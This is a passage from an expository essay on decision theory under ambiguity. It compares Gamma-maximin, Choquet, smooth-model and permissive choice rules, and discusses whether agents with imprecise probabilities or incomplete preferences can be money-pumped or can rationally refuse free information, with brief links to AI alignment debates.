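The simplest rule that fits the Ellsberg preferences is *Gamma-maximin*, also called maxmin expected utility. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. An agent that follows it calculates a bet's expected utility under every probability function in its set Q, and values the bet at the lowest result:

V(f) = min over p in Q of EUₚ(f).

Let $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. The red bet is worth 1/3 under every function in the set. The black bet is worth 0 because the urn may contain no black balls, and the red-or-yellow bet is worth 1/3 because the urn may contain no yellow balls. The black-or-yellow bet is always worth 2/3. The agent therefore has both of Ellsberg's preferences. It doesn't believe that the urn has any particular contents, since it values the black bet as if the urn had no black balls and the red-or-yellow bet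 as if the urn had no yellow balls.

Gamma-maximin is very pessimistic, but there are milder versions. One takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, and produces the Ellsberg preferences whenever the lowest has more than half the weight. Ellsberg considered a rule that takes a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility on the agent's best estimate. If the best estimate is 30 black and 30 yellow balls and the weights are equal, the black bet is worth 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6, and the red-or-yellow bet is worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2.

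*Choquet expected utility*, which Schmeidler also developed, replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up. The weight v(E) of an event runs from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one, and never falls when the event becomes broader. The agent lists the events from worst to best and applies Buchak's formula, with v(E) in place of the risk function of E's probability:

CEU = u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ v(Eᵢ or … or Eₙ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

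For the urn, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/9 each, red or yellow 4/9, and black or yellow 2/3. The separate weights for black and yellow add up to only 2/9, which is how the model represents the agent's reluctance to bet on either alone. Because the only prizes have utilities 0 and 1, each bet's value equals the weight of the event it is on. These values match those given by Gamma-maximin for an agent certain that the urn contains at least 10 black and 10 yellow balls, since 10 out of 90 is 1/9.

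In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a *smooth model*, in which the agent has probabilities for the possible contents of the urn as well as for the draw. The agent calculates a bet's expected utility for each possible urn, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes bets whose expected utility varies from urn to urn. Suppose the agent considers the urn equally likely to contain 60 black balls or none, and φ is the square root. A bet on black has expected utility 2/3 or 0, so its average transformed value is 1/2 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.41, the same as for a bet with a known 1/6 chance of winning. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility, and as φ becomes more concave, the model approaches Gamma-maximin. All the agent's probabilities are exact, so the model represents ambiguity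 aversion without imprecise belief.

| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Gamma-maximin | Choquet | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.17 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0.62 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

(The figures for the smooth model are the known chances of winning that the agent would find equally good.)

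All three models rank every pair of bets, so they satisfy Completeness, but they can violate Independence. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* shows this for Gamma-maximin with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Bet C pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while bet D pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Gamma-maximin compares bets by their lowest expected value, which is £0 for C and £2 for D, so the agent prefers D. Suppose a fair die then decides, with equal probability, whether the agent gets the bet it chose or a third bet, which pays £6 on tails and nothing on heads. Choosing C now gives an average of £5 if the coin lands heads and £3 if it lands tails, while choosing D gives £1 and £7. The lowest expected values are now £3 for C and £1 for D, so the agent prefers C. The preference reverses because the third bet hedges C by paying on tails, when C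 pays nothing, and Independence does not allow such a reversal.

Another of Bradley's cases shows how much gamma-maximin's recommendation depends on which probabilities are in the set. One bet pays £1 if the next toss of the same coin lands heads. Another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and a penny otherwise. Gamma-maximin selects the second bet, because it pays a penny even if the coin never lands heads. With a fair coin, the second bet is worth about 1p and the first is worth 50p. The result is absurd, but it comes from including a zero chance of heads in the set. If the chance of heads were between 10% and 90%, the first bet would be worth at least 10p and the agent would choose it.

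### Rules that leave gaps

Some defenders of imprecise probabilities propose rules that determine only which options are permissible, because they don't want to reduce a bet to a single value. Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the set. Peter Walley's rule, *maximality*, permits an option unless a single rival has higher expected utility under every function in the set.

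In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a case where these rules disagree with each other and with Gamma-maximin. The case can be put in terms of three options and a coin whose chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4.

| Option | Utility on heads | Utility on tails | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
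|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 | 0 | rejects | permits | permits |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 1 | rejects | permits | permits |
| Sure thing | 0.4 | 0.4 | selects | rejects | permits |

Each bet has an expected utility of 0.25 at worst, so Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.4. But the sure 0.4 beats the bet on heads only if the chance of heads is below 40%, and it beats the bet on tails only if that chance is above 60%. These can't both be true, so the sure 0.4 is never the best of the three options, and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it because neither bet beats it under every probability function; each bet does worse when its winning outcome is unlikely.

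Bradley prefers maximality because, under E-admissibility, the agent may choose the sure thing over either bet alone but not when both bets are available. He compares this to a diner who would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, and who should therefore be willing to choose steak from all three. But an agent that can toss a fair coin of its own to decide which bet to take has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the unknown chance is. That is better than the sure 0.4, so rejecting the sure thing, as E-admissibility does, seems right. Schervish and colleagues report Walley's proof that the two rules agree when the agent can randomize among its options in this way, provided the set of functions is convex and includes its endpoints.

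The permissive rules produce preferential gaps. In a direct choice between the bet on heads and the sure 0.4, neither has higher expected utility under every probability function in the agent's set, so the agent prefers neither. The agent still has no preference if the sure amount rises to 0.41, so its preferences violate Completeness. They still satisfy Independence, because if one option has higher expected utility than another under every function, mixing both with a third option in the same proportion cannot change that.

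To rule out Gamma-maximin, supporters of the coherence argument must therefore show that violating Independence leads to exploitation, and to rule out the permissive rules, they must show that having preferential gaps does.

The permissive rules allow Ellsberg's preferences but do not explain them. The black bet could be better or worse than the red one, so the agent may choose either, and the same is true of the other two bets. Levi's full theory adds a further test: among the options that pass his earlier tests, the agent takes the one with the best worst outcome. A drawback of such a test is that an option the agent doesn't choose can reverse its choice between two others, as another of Bradley's examples shows. With a coin of completely unknown bias, an agent chooses a sure £3 over a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, since both are E-admissible and the sure sum has the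 better worst case. If the agent is also offered a bet that pays £8 on tails and loses £1 on heads, the £3 is no longer best under any probability function, so the agent takes the £10 bet instead.

### Risk-weighted utility as a worst case

Buchak's theory and Gamma-maximin have different motivations, but their mathematics is closely related for a cautious agent. With linear utility and r(p) = p², a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an REU of $25. Gamma-maximin gives the same value if the chance of heads could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, since the lowest expectation is 1/4 × $100 = $25. The same bet on tails is also worth $25 under both rules.

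If an agent has probability function p and any convex risk function r, her REU for every gamble equals the gamble's lowest expected utility over a set of probability functions. The set contains every probability function that gives each event E a probability of at least r(p(E)). For the fair coin, where r(1/2) = 1/4, heads and tails must each have a probability of at least 1/4.

To see why, compare REU with expected utility under any q in the set. Both start with the utility of the worst outcome and add the same increases, but expected utility weights each increase by q's probability of getting at least that much. These weights are never smaller than the REU weights, so no q in the set gives a lower total. One function has the same weights as REU, and convexity guarantees that it belongs to the set. For example, Buchak's gamble offers $1, $2 or $4 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The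 function that matches r(p) = p² gives those prizes probabilities of 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%, so the expected value is 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.25 = $1.375, the same as the REU.

The risk-weighted agent is sure that the chance of heads is 1/2, so the set represents its caution rather than any doubt about whether the coin is fair. Caution and doubt can lead to different choices when some odds are known and others are not. If the risk-weighted agent also gives heads a probability of 1/2 for an untested coin, it values a $100 bet on either coin at $25. A Gamma-maximin agent that considers chances from 1/4 to 3/4 for the untested coin, but only 1/2 for the fair coin, values the bet on the untested coin at $25 and the bet on the fair coin at $50.

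Gamma-maximin is the more general rule, because many sets do not come from a single probability function and a risk function. The set for Ellsberg's urn is one of them, since no risk-weighted agent has the Ellsberg preferences. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from alignment research, also evaluates options by their worst case, over sets of more general objects called affine measures.)

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

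These models describe agents with the Ellsberg preferences without showing that the preferences are reasonable. Nehring (2016) complains that the usual models merely reject an axiom, which gives people who make Ellsberg's choices "a friendly pat on the shoulder". The models give little basis for telling a reasoned response to missing evidence from a careless use of probabilities.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity-averse preferences are a mistake. If these preferences were rational, they argue, it could also be rational to let sunk costs affect a decision or to refuse free information. They also object that there is no useful way to update the so-called beliefs in models of ambiguity aversion. They think people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have manipulated them,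 so it makes sense to be wary, and people carry this wariness over to experiments where it is out of place.

The urn example gives this explanation some support. No single mix of balls is bad for both of the bets that people avoid. Filling the urn with yellow balls would cheat people who bet on black, but it would make red or yellow a certain winner. Someone who holds the red bet and the black-or-yellow bet on the same draw gets exactly $100 whatever the color, and so does someone who holds the other two. Even a Gamma-maximin agent would be indifferent between these pairs if it considered the two choices together. Suspicion could justify both of the usual choices only if the experimenter could change the balls between them.

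Siniscalchi replies that "there is no fundamental canon of rationality" by which everyone should find these choices embarrassing. He accepts that rational preferences must be transitive and must not lead to strictly dominated choices. Beyond that, he would ask whether people still hold their preferences after thinking them over. He argues that the odd behavior reflects a trade-off. A theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, require dynamic consistency, or require separability, and it can do any two of these in full but not all three. On his account, an agent that refuses free information still values information, but places more value on being able to commit itself.

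This shows that a person with the Ellsberg preferences can be consistent by their own standards. But those standards are undemanding, and meeting them does not answer Nehring, since someone might be comfortable with an arbitrary dislike of certain urns.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, in *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* (2020), challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is ever desirable, which is the main practical reason writers have given for using imprecise probabilities in decisions. If she is right, an agent that only wants to choose well may not need them. Her challenge does not affect the toothpaste case, which is about what the evidence supports. Someone could accept imprecise beliefs on those grounds and still regard ambiguity aversion as a mistake, but they would need a rule for acting on such beliefs. Elga argues that no acceptable rule exists, and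 his argument depends on what an agent with imprecise probabilities does when offered two bets in a row.

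## Whether agents without precise probabilities can be exploited

A money pump against an agent with preferential gaps has to rely on choices that the agent's preferences don't settle. Gamma-maximin leaves no such gaps, so exploiting an agent that follows it requires a different kind of pump.

### A pump the agent can decline

A ticket pays $100 if the earlier coin, whose chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4, lands heads. An agent that values money linearly and follows either permissive rule has no preference between the ticket and $41, or between the ticket and $40. If the agent starts with $41, a dealer can offer to exchange the $41 for the ticket, and then the ticket for $40. The rules permit both exchanges, and an agent that makes both loses a dollar and gains nothing in return.

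The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this scheme in 1997. It involves an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and an option B that the agent can't rank against either. The agent trades A for B and then B for A−, although it knew about both offers from the start and could have kept A.

Unlike the job candidate in the dean's office, who preferred every exchange he made, this agent never prefers to accept an offer. Its preferences permit it to lose the dollar but do not force it to. It can keep its $41, or take the ticket and hold on to it, and neither result is dominated. If it tosses a fair coin to decide on each offer, it has a one in four chance of accepting both and losing the dollar.

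The width of the gap also limits the loss. The dealer could offer as little as $25 for the ticket, and the agent would lose $16 by accepting. The agent would refuse anything lower, because the ticket is worth more than that under every probability function it considers.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley's rule prevents this exploitation. Under the rule, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up $41 for the ticket therefore won't trade the ticket for $40. It has no preference between the ticket and $40, so keeping the ticket doesn't go against its preferences.

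Thornley proves that, even in a longer sequence, the rule never requires the agent to pass over something it prefers. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If it preferred A to both, it would foresee this and take A. So if it goes on, at least one of B and C is not worse than A. Now suppose that B is worse than A, so that the rule requires C. If the agent preferred B to C, then by transitivity it would also prefer A to C, and both B and C would be worse than A. Since at least one of them is not, the agent does not prefer B to C. The same reasoning covers choices with more than three possible results.

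Petersen proved more general results, which also allow for chance events, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, an agent sets aside every available plan that it likes less than another. It may then follow any remaining plan that it did not rank below another remaining plan at an earlier stage. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The agent's gains depend on how it handles a sequence of choices.

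| Way of choosing | What Petersen establishes |
|---|---|
| Myopic | If there are no chance events, the agent's preferences never force it into a loss, though it may still stumble into one |
| Naive (choosing a plan afresh at each stage) | The agent never follows a dominated plan, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterward |
| Sophisticated | The agent never follows a dominated plan, even without that condition |
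| Resolute | The agent never follows a dominated plan, because it picks an undominated one and keeps to it |

The result in the first row of the table needs only a weaker rule that ignores the agent's earlier rankings. The weaker rule is not enough for sophisticated choice, because Petersen gives a case in which a sophisticated agent that uses it follows a dominated plan.

Petersen's proofs are for agents with precise probabilities, whose preferences have gaps because they can't compare some values. A similar argument works for gaps that come from imprecise probabilities. Suppose an agent starts with a plan that is best under one of its probability functions, and updates all the functions by Bayes's rule as it learns more. If that function gave positive probability to what has happened so far, the rest of the plan is still best under the updated function. E-admissibility therefore permits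 the agent to continue, and it never has to choose against a preference. If the function gives every state positive probability, no other plan dominates the one the agent follows.

### Whether the gaps survive

Thornley's rule makes choices depend on history. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and the same ticket, and a dealer offers each of them $40 for it. The agent that gave up $41 to get its ticket must refuse, while the agent that found its ticket in the street may accept. This violates separability, so Gustafsson would call the rule irrational. But the violation is milder than the risk-weighted agent's, because that agent kept its million while preferring the lottery, whereas this one has no present preference to override. A designer would only have to make sure the system records its past offers.

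Another objection is that an agent following such a rule may end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that such a system need not follow a dominated plan. He credits a colleague with changing his mind.

The essay's example is a pair of friends, also called John and David, who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. John's utilities are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. David's are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 60% chance that they will have anchovy and be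 offered pepperoni. John would veto the first exchange and David the second, so neither would happen.

They can do better by signing a contract beforehand. John gives up his veto, and David agrees to give up his if a coin lands heads. They now have a 30% chance each of moving from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni. The overall chance of anchovy stays the same, but a 30% chance of mushroom becomes a 30% chance of pepperoni, so each friend gains 0.3 units of utility on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without such gaps are stable. They don't present the argument as rigorous, and they note some of its assumptions, for example that the friends expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

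Petersen denies that this shows incomplete preferences to be a handicap. An agent that compares whole plans already prefers more pepperoni and less mushroom with the same chance of anchovy, so it will choose such a plan without rewriting its preferences. Whether an agent carrying out such a plan still has incomplete preferences in any sense that matters is harder to settle. Petersen thinks it does, and compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Wentworth replied that safety researchers care about what an agent does rather than what it was once permitted to do. On his view, Petersen's agent completes its preferences when it picks a plan.

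Repeated trades make the dispute clearer. Suppose an agent with a gap between apples and oranges knows it will be able to buy an orange for 4 apples on Monday and sell one for 2 apples on Tuesday. Each trade is permissible alone, but making both would leave it with 2 fewer apples. If it treats the two days as one sequence, it will not make both trades. Wentworth is right that if it treats a year of such offers the same way, its trades will fit a single exchange rate, much like those of an expected-utility maximizer. But the agent's preferences don't determine the rate, so another agent with the same preferences might settle on a different one.

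Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. The rule can then require an agent to pick one of two options that it can't compare, because it once turned down something better than the other. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, its choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes, however many choices it has faced.

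Bales, who suspects that the pump succeeds but doesn't argue for it, treats a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another. The preferences of an agent that follows Thornley's rule are hard to describe this way, because its choice between the ticket and $40 depends on what it has already turned down. A model with one complete ranking could fit all of the agent's choices in one series of trades and still fail to predict its choices in the next.

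### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities is about a missed gain. Someone offers an agent Bet A, which loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Immediately afterward, they offer Bet B, which wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows about both offers from the start, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather between the offers. Taking both bets yields $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both is dominated.

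Considered alone, Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Any precise probability meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent who has one never refuses both bets. Elga's argument is aimed at an agent whose probability for rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%.

| Plan | Expected gain if rain is 10% likely | Expected gain if rain is 80% likely | Lowest |
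|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Take only A | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Take only B | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 | $5 |

A myopic agent that follows Gamma-maximin compares each bet with doing nothing. Each bet's lowest expected value is negative, so the agent refuses both and misses the $5 it would have gained by accepting them together.

A sophisticated agent works out its second choice first. If it has already taken A, it would take B, because adding B gives it a sure $5, while the lowest expected value of holding A alone is −$5. If it has refused A, it would refuse B too and get nothing. It therefore takes both bets and collects the $5. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that such an agent always takes at least one of Elga's bets, whatever its range of probabilities. If rain is more than 40% likely under every probability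 function in its range, an agent that has refused A will take B. If some function makes rain 40% likely or less, refusing A has a lowest expected value of at most $0, while taking A guarantees an expected gain of at least $5, because the agent can add B. The proof assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally later, to remember what it did, and to keep the same opinion about the weather.

Elga lists Gamma-maximin among the rules that permit an agent to refuse both bets. Chandler points out that Elga's reasoning values each bet as if the other didn't exist, although the agent knows about both. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich also defend the rule against Elga.

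Foresight doesn't help the permissive rules in the same way. Suppose an agent that follows E-admissibility expects to decide on Bet B by tossing a fair coin, whether or not it takes Bet A. Under its probability function that makes rain 80% likely, refusing A is worth an average of $5, because the agent will end up with either Bet B, worth $10, or nothing. Taking A is worth an average of $0, because the agent will end up with either both bets, worth $5, or A alone, worth −$5. Refusing A is therefore best under that function. When the agent is offered Bet B, refusing it is best under the function that makes rain 10% likely. So E-admissibility permits the agent to refuse both bets, and Chandler proves that maximality does too.

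Some defenders of permissive rules accept this result. Levi thought it too rigid to require an agent to use the same probability function for every choice. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against these defenders, and asks readers to imagine someone who cares only about money turning down both bets.

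Elga also considers stricter rules. One would have an agent narrow its range of probabilities to fit what it has just done, so that after refusing Bet A it thinks rain at least 60% likely and takes Bet B. But then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence. Another rule would forbid agents from breaking their plans, so that an agent that refused A while planning to take B would have to take B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, her options have the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered it to her, so he concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one situation but not in the other. He thinks a ban on breaking plans is implausible unless she minds breaking them.

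Sally's case is a problem for Thornley's rule, which treats an agent that refused A differently from one that was never offered it. An agent that refuses A has turned down a sure $5, so the rule requires it to take B rather than end up with nothing. A sophisticated Gamma-maximin agent with Sally's beliefs passes Elga's test. It refuses B whenever it doesn't have A, whether it refused A or was never offered it. It accepts B only if it has A, and then its position really is different, because each bet covers the losses on the other.

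Bradley and the philosopher Katie Steele made a related point in their 2014 reply to Elga, arguing that an agent's earlier decision about one bet can properly affect its decision about the other. They also rejected the requirement that an agent's sequence of choices never be dominated, because, they said, it doesn't help someone decide what to do now. That reply would be stronger if the agent discovered the dominance only afterward. In Elga's case, the agent can see before the first bet that refusing both would cost it $5, and it can use this knowledge when deciding about Bet A.

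### Paying for commitment at Ellsberg's urn

Problems for gamma-maximin arise when an agent learns something between its choices. For example, someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100. If it isn't, the agent chooses between a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black.

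Before the draw, planning to choose red amounts to taking the red-or-yellow bet, which the agent values at $33.33. Planning to choose black amounts to taking the black-or-yellow bet, which the agent values at $66.67. The agent therefore plans to choose black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If the urn contains k black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + k). The agent updates all its probability functions in this way, so the chance of red ranges from 1/3, if there are 60 black balls, to 1, if there are none. The chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected value is now $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the agent chooses red.

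Before the announcement, the agent's plan paid on both yellow and black, so any shortage of black balls was offset by extra yellow ones. Once yellow was ruled out, the agent was left with a bet on black alone and was fully exposed to the uncertainty about how many black balls there were.

A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so it values the unrestricted choice at only $33.33 and will pay up to $33.33 to commit itself in advance to black. If the organizers charge $30, the agent wins $70 if the ball is black or yellow and loses $30 if it is red. It would have been $30 better off with any color if it had kept its money and chosen black anyway, so this is a money pump. The agent will pay up to a third of the prize, whereas the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² paid at most $9,900 to protect $1 million, or about 1%.

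The price depends on how ambiguous the urn is. The table shows the lowest expected values for agents that are certain the urn contains at least n black balls and at least n yellow balls, for different values of n.

| Minimum of each color | Plan to choose red | Plan to choose black | Red after "not yellow" | Black after "not yellow" | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $33.33 | $0 | $33.33 |
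| 10 | $44.44 | $66.67 | $37.50 | $25 | $22.22 |
| 20 | $55.56 | $66.67 | $42.86 | $40 | $11.11 |
| 30 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

The preference reverses in every row except the last, where the agent knows exactly what the urn contains. So the pump can still exploit an agent whose probabilities are only slightly imprecise, but the agent can lose only a little.

A resolute agent would stick to black and pay nothing. An agent with a permissive rule does not have to pay, because it has no preference between red and black before or after the announcement. An agent could also keep Gamma-maximin and change how it updates its beliefs, as in infra-Bayesianism.

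### Beliefs that fit the order of the news

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a restriction on beliefs that prevents such reversals. Each probability function in an agent's set assigns probabilities to the news the agent may get first and to what may follow each piece of news. The set is *rectangular* if it contains every function made by taking the probabilities of the first news from one function in the set and the probabilities of what follows each piece of news from any others.

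The original beliefs about Ellsberg's urn fail this test when the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. If there are 60 black balls, the ball is certain not to be yellow, and the chance of red is then 1/3. If there are no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3, but a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red. In both cases, the overall chance of red is 1/3, as it must be with 30 red balls out of 90. A rectangular set must also include beliefs that take one of these chances from each case. Combining the two certainties makes the overall chance of red 1, and combining the two chances of 1/3 makes it 1/9.

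With this enlarged set, a plan to choose black has a lowest expected value of $0, because one probability function in the set makes the ball certain to be red. The lowest expected value of a plan to choose red is still $33.33. The agent therefore prefers red both before the draw and after the announcement, and has no reason to pay for a commitment. In general, if the set is rectangular, a Gamma-maximin agent can work backward through a decision tree, taking the lowest expected value at each stage, and reach the same answer as if it had evaluated the whole plan at the start.

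To get this consistency, the agent has to disregard its knowledge that there are exactly 30 red balls and act as if there might be anywhere from 10 to 90. It also loses one of Ellsberg's two preferences, since it now ranks a bet on red or yellow above a bet on black or yellow. In the trade-off Siniscalchi described, rectangularity keeps dynamic consistency and separability by limiting the agent's attitudes to ambiguity.

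Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. Suppose the organizers instead announce whether the ball is red. The chance of red is 1/3 under every function in the set, and if the ball isn't red, the chance of black may be anything from 0 to 1. Since every value in that range can be combined with the 1/3 chance of red, the original set is rectangular for this announcement, and the agent can keep both of Ellsberg's preferences without any reversal. But an exploiter who controls the announcements would choose to announce whether the ball is yellow. For rectangularity to protect an agent, its designers would have to know the order in which it will learn things, or make its beliefs so vague that the order doesn't matter.

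### A different prior for each problem

Even if an agent avoids all these traps by choosing whole plans, Wald's complete class theorem implies that an undominated plan maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, or *prior*. A version of this result holds for Gamma-maximin. If the agent can randomize among its options, and its set of probability functions is convex and includes its endpoints, then the plan it selects is best under at least one function in the set. Schervish and colleagues show that this can fail when the set leaves out its endpoints.

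A supporter of the coherence argument could therefore say that a Gamma-maximin agent is an expected-utility maximizer after all. But the prior that fits its choices may change from one problem to the next, as it did for the cautious agent offered two bets on the rain. If the agent can either pay $10 for the red bet or take the black bet for free, it pays, because the red bet is worth $23.33 after the fee and the black bet's lowest expected value is $0. In a separate problem, it pays $10 for the black-or-yellow bet instead of taking the red-or-yellow bet for free. An expected-utility maximizer would make both choices only if it expected fewer black balls in the first problem than in the second.

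| Problem | The agent's choice | Expected number of black balls that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Red less $10, or black | Red less $10 | 21 or fewer |
| Black or yellow less $10, or red or yellow | Black or yellow less $10 | 39 or more |
| Both choices together, on the same draw | Black, and red or yellow | 21 to 39 |

No single prior fits the choices in both of the first two rows. If the agent faces both choices at once, the bets it paid for would give it $80 after $20 in fees, while the free bets would give it $100 whatever the color. An agent that looks at the whole problem takes the free bets, so nobody can exploit it, and its choices fit a third range of priors. An expected-utility maximizer would use the same prior in all three problems.

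Even within one problem, the prior may not explain what the agent does. A Gamma-maximin agent choosing between a bet on heads and a bet on tails may hedge by tossing its own fair coin to decide. The only prior that fits this plan gives heads a probability of 1/2. But an expected-utility maximizer with that prior is indifferent between the bets, so it has no reason to toss a coin.

A supporter might answer that an AI's whole existence is a single decision problem, so one prior would fit everything it did. The theorem allows this if the AI evaluates its whole future as one plan and keeps to it. A sophisticated agent that pays $30 at the urn follows a dominated plan, so no prior that gives every color positive probability fits its behavior. If an AI does keep to one plan for its whole future, the prior depends on all the offers it might ever receive, and a copy in different surroundings could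 fit a different prior. To find the prior, an observer would first have to list those offers and work out what Gamma-maximin recommends, which would already predict the AI's behavior without the prior.

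## Refused information, repeated gambles and the choice of one's own decision rule

An agent that nobody can exploit may still have reasons to give up its decision rule. The rule may lead it to avoid free information or turn down a long series of favorable bets. The agent may even prefer to let someone with a different rule choose for it.

### Free information

It seems sensible to look at relevant evidence before making a decision if looking takes no money, time or effort. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, by an expected-utility maximizer's present probabilities, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once, and in some decisions a higher one. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) lists the assumptions. The agent knows which decision it will face, and that it will update its probabilities by Bayes's rule and then maximize expected utility.

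Suppose the evidence will be one of several results E₁, E₂ and so on, and let EU(a | Eᵢ) be the expected utility of option a once the agent has learned Eᵢ. Then

maxₐ Σ P(Eᵢ) EU(a | Eᵢ) ≤ Σ P(Eᵢ) maxₐ EU(a | Eᵢ).

The left side is the value of choosing now, when the agent has to take the same option whatever the evidence would have shown. The right side is the value of looking at the evidence first, when the agent can take the best option for each result. The agent can still take the option it would have chosen without looking, so the right side is never lower.

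An agent with a convex risk function may prefer not to receive free information. Suppose a landowner can sell a plot for $10 million or drill on it, with a 50% chance of finding oil worth $13 million and a 50% chance of getting nothing. A free survey gives the right answer 90% of the time. She values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². If the survey indicates oil, drilling is worth 0.9² × 13 = $10.53 million to her, so she will drill. Otherwise she will sell. Before the survey, this plan gives her a 45% chance of $13 million, a 50% chance of $10 million and a 5% chance of nothing. She values it at 0.95² × 10 + 0.45² × 3 ≈ $9.63 million, so she prefers to sell without the survey.

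| Plan | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Sell without looking | $10 million | $10 million |
| Look, and drill if the survey indicates oil | $10.85 million | $9.63 million |
| Look, and sell whatever the survey indicates | $10 million | $10 million |

The landowner can foresee that she would drill, so she prefers not to see the survey. Refusing it is not in itself a dominated plan, since she gets the same $10 million as she would by looking and selling anyway. But she would also pay up to $367,500 to avoid the survey, and paying would be a dominated plan, as in the ticket sequence. Her aversion depends on the oil's value. Below about $12.3 million, she would sell whatever the survey indicated, and above about $14.8 million, she would want to see it.

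The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this problem extends beyond Buchak's theory to any agent that violates Independence but satisfies separability. Such an agent will sometimes prefer not to have free information.

Buchak accepts this consequence and replies that evidence can mislead. The survey has a 5% chance of indicating oil where there is none, and the landowner would then end up with nothing instead of $10 million. If it is reasonable to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, that includes this one. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2020) that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to form accurate beliefs.

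The survey is dangerous to the landowner only because she will act on it. If she could rely on herself to sell regardless, the survey would neither harm nor help her. An expected-utility maximizer would gain $850,000 on average from the same survey. The landowner knows this and still prefers the guarantee, so missing out on that average gain gives her no reason to change her attitude to risk, though she does have a reason to become better at keeping to plans.

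Free information can also be unwelcome to an agent with imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin but not yet shown the result, and the agent can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. The expected profit is $10 under every probability function in the agent's set, so the agent buys the ticket. Now suppose the agent can first consult the stranger with the bag, who has seen the coin and knows whether the next object is toothpaste. The stranger will reveal only whether the two facts match, which they do if the coin landed heads and the object is toothpaste, or if the coin landed tails and the object is something else.

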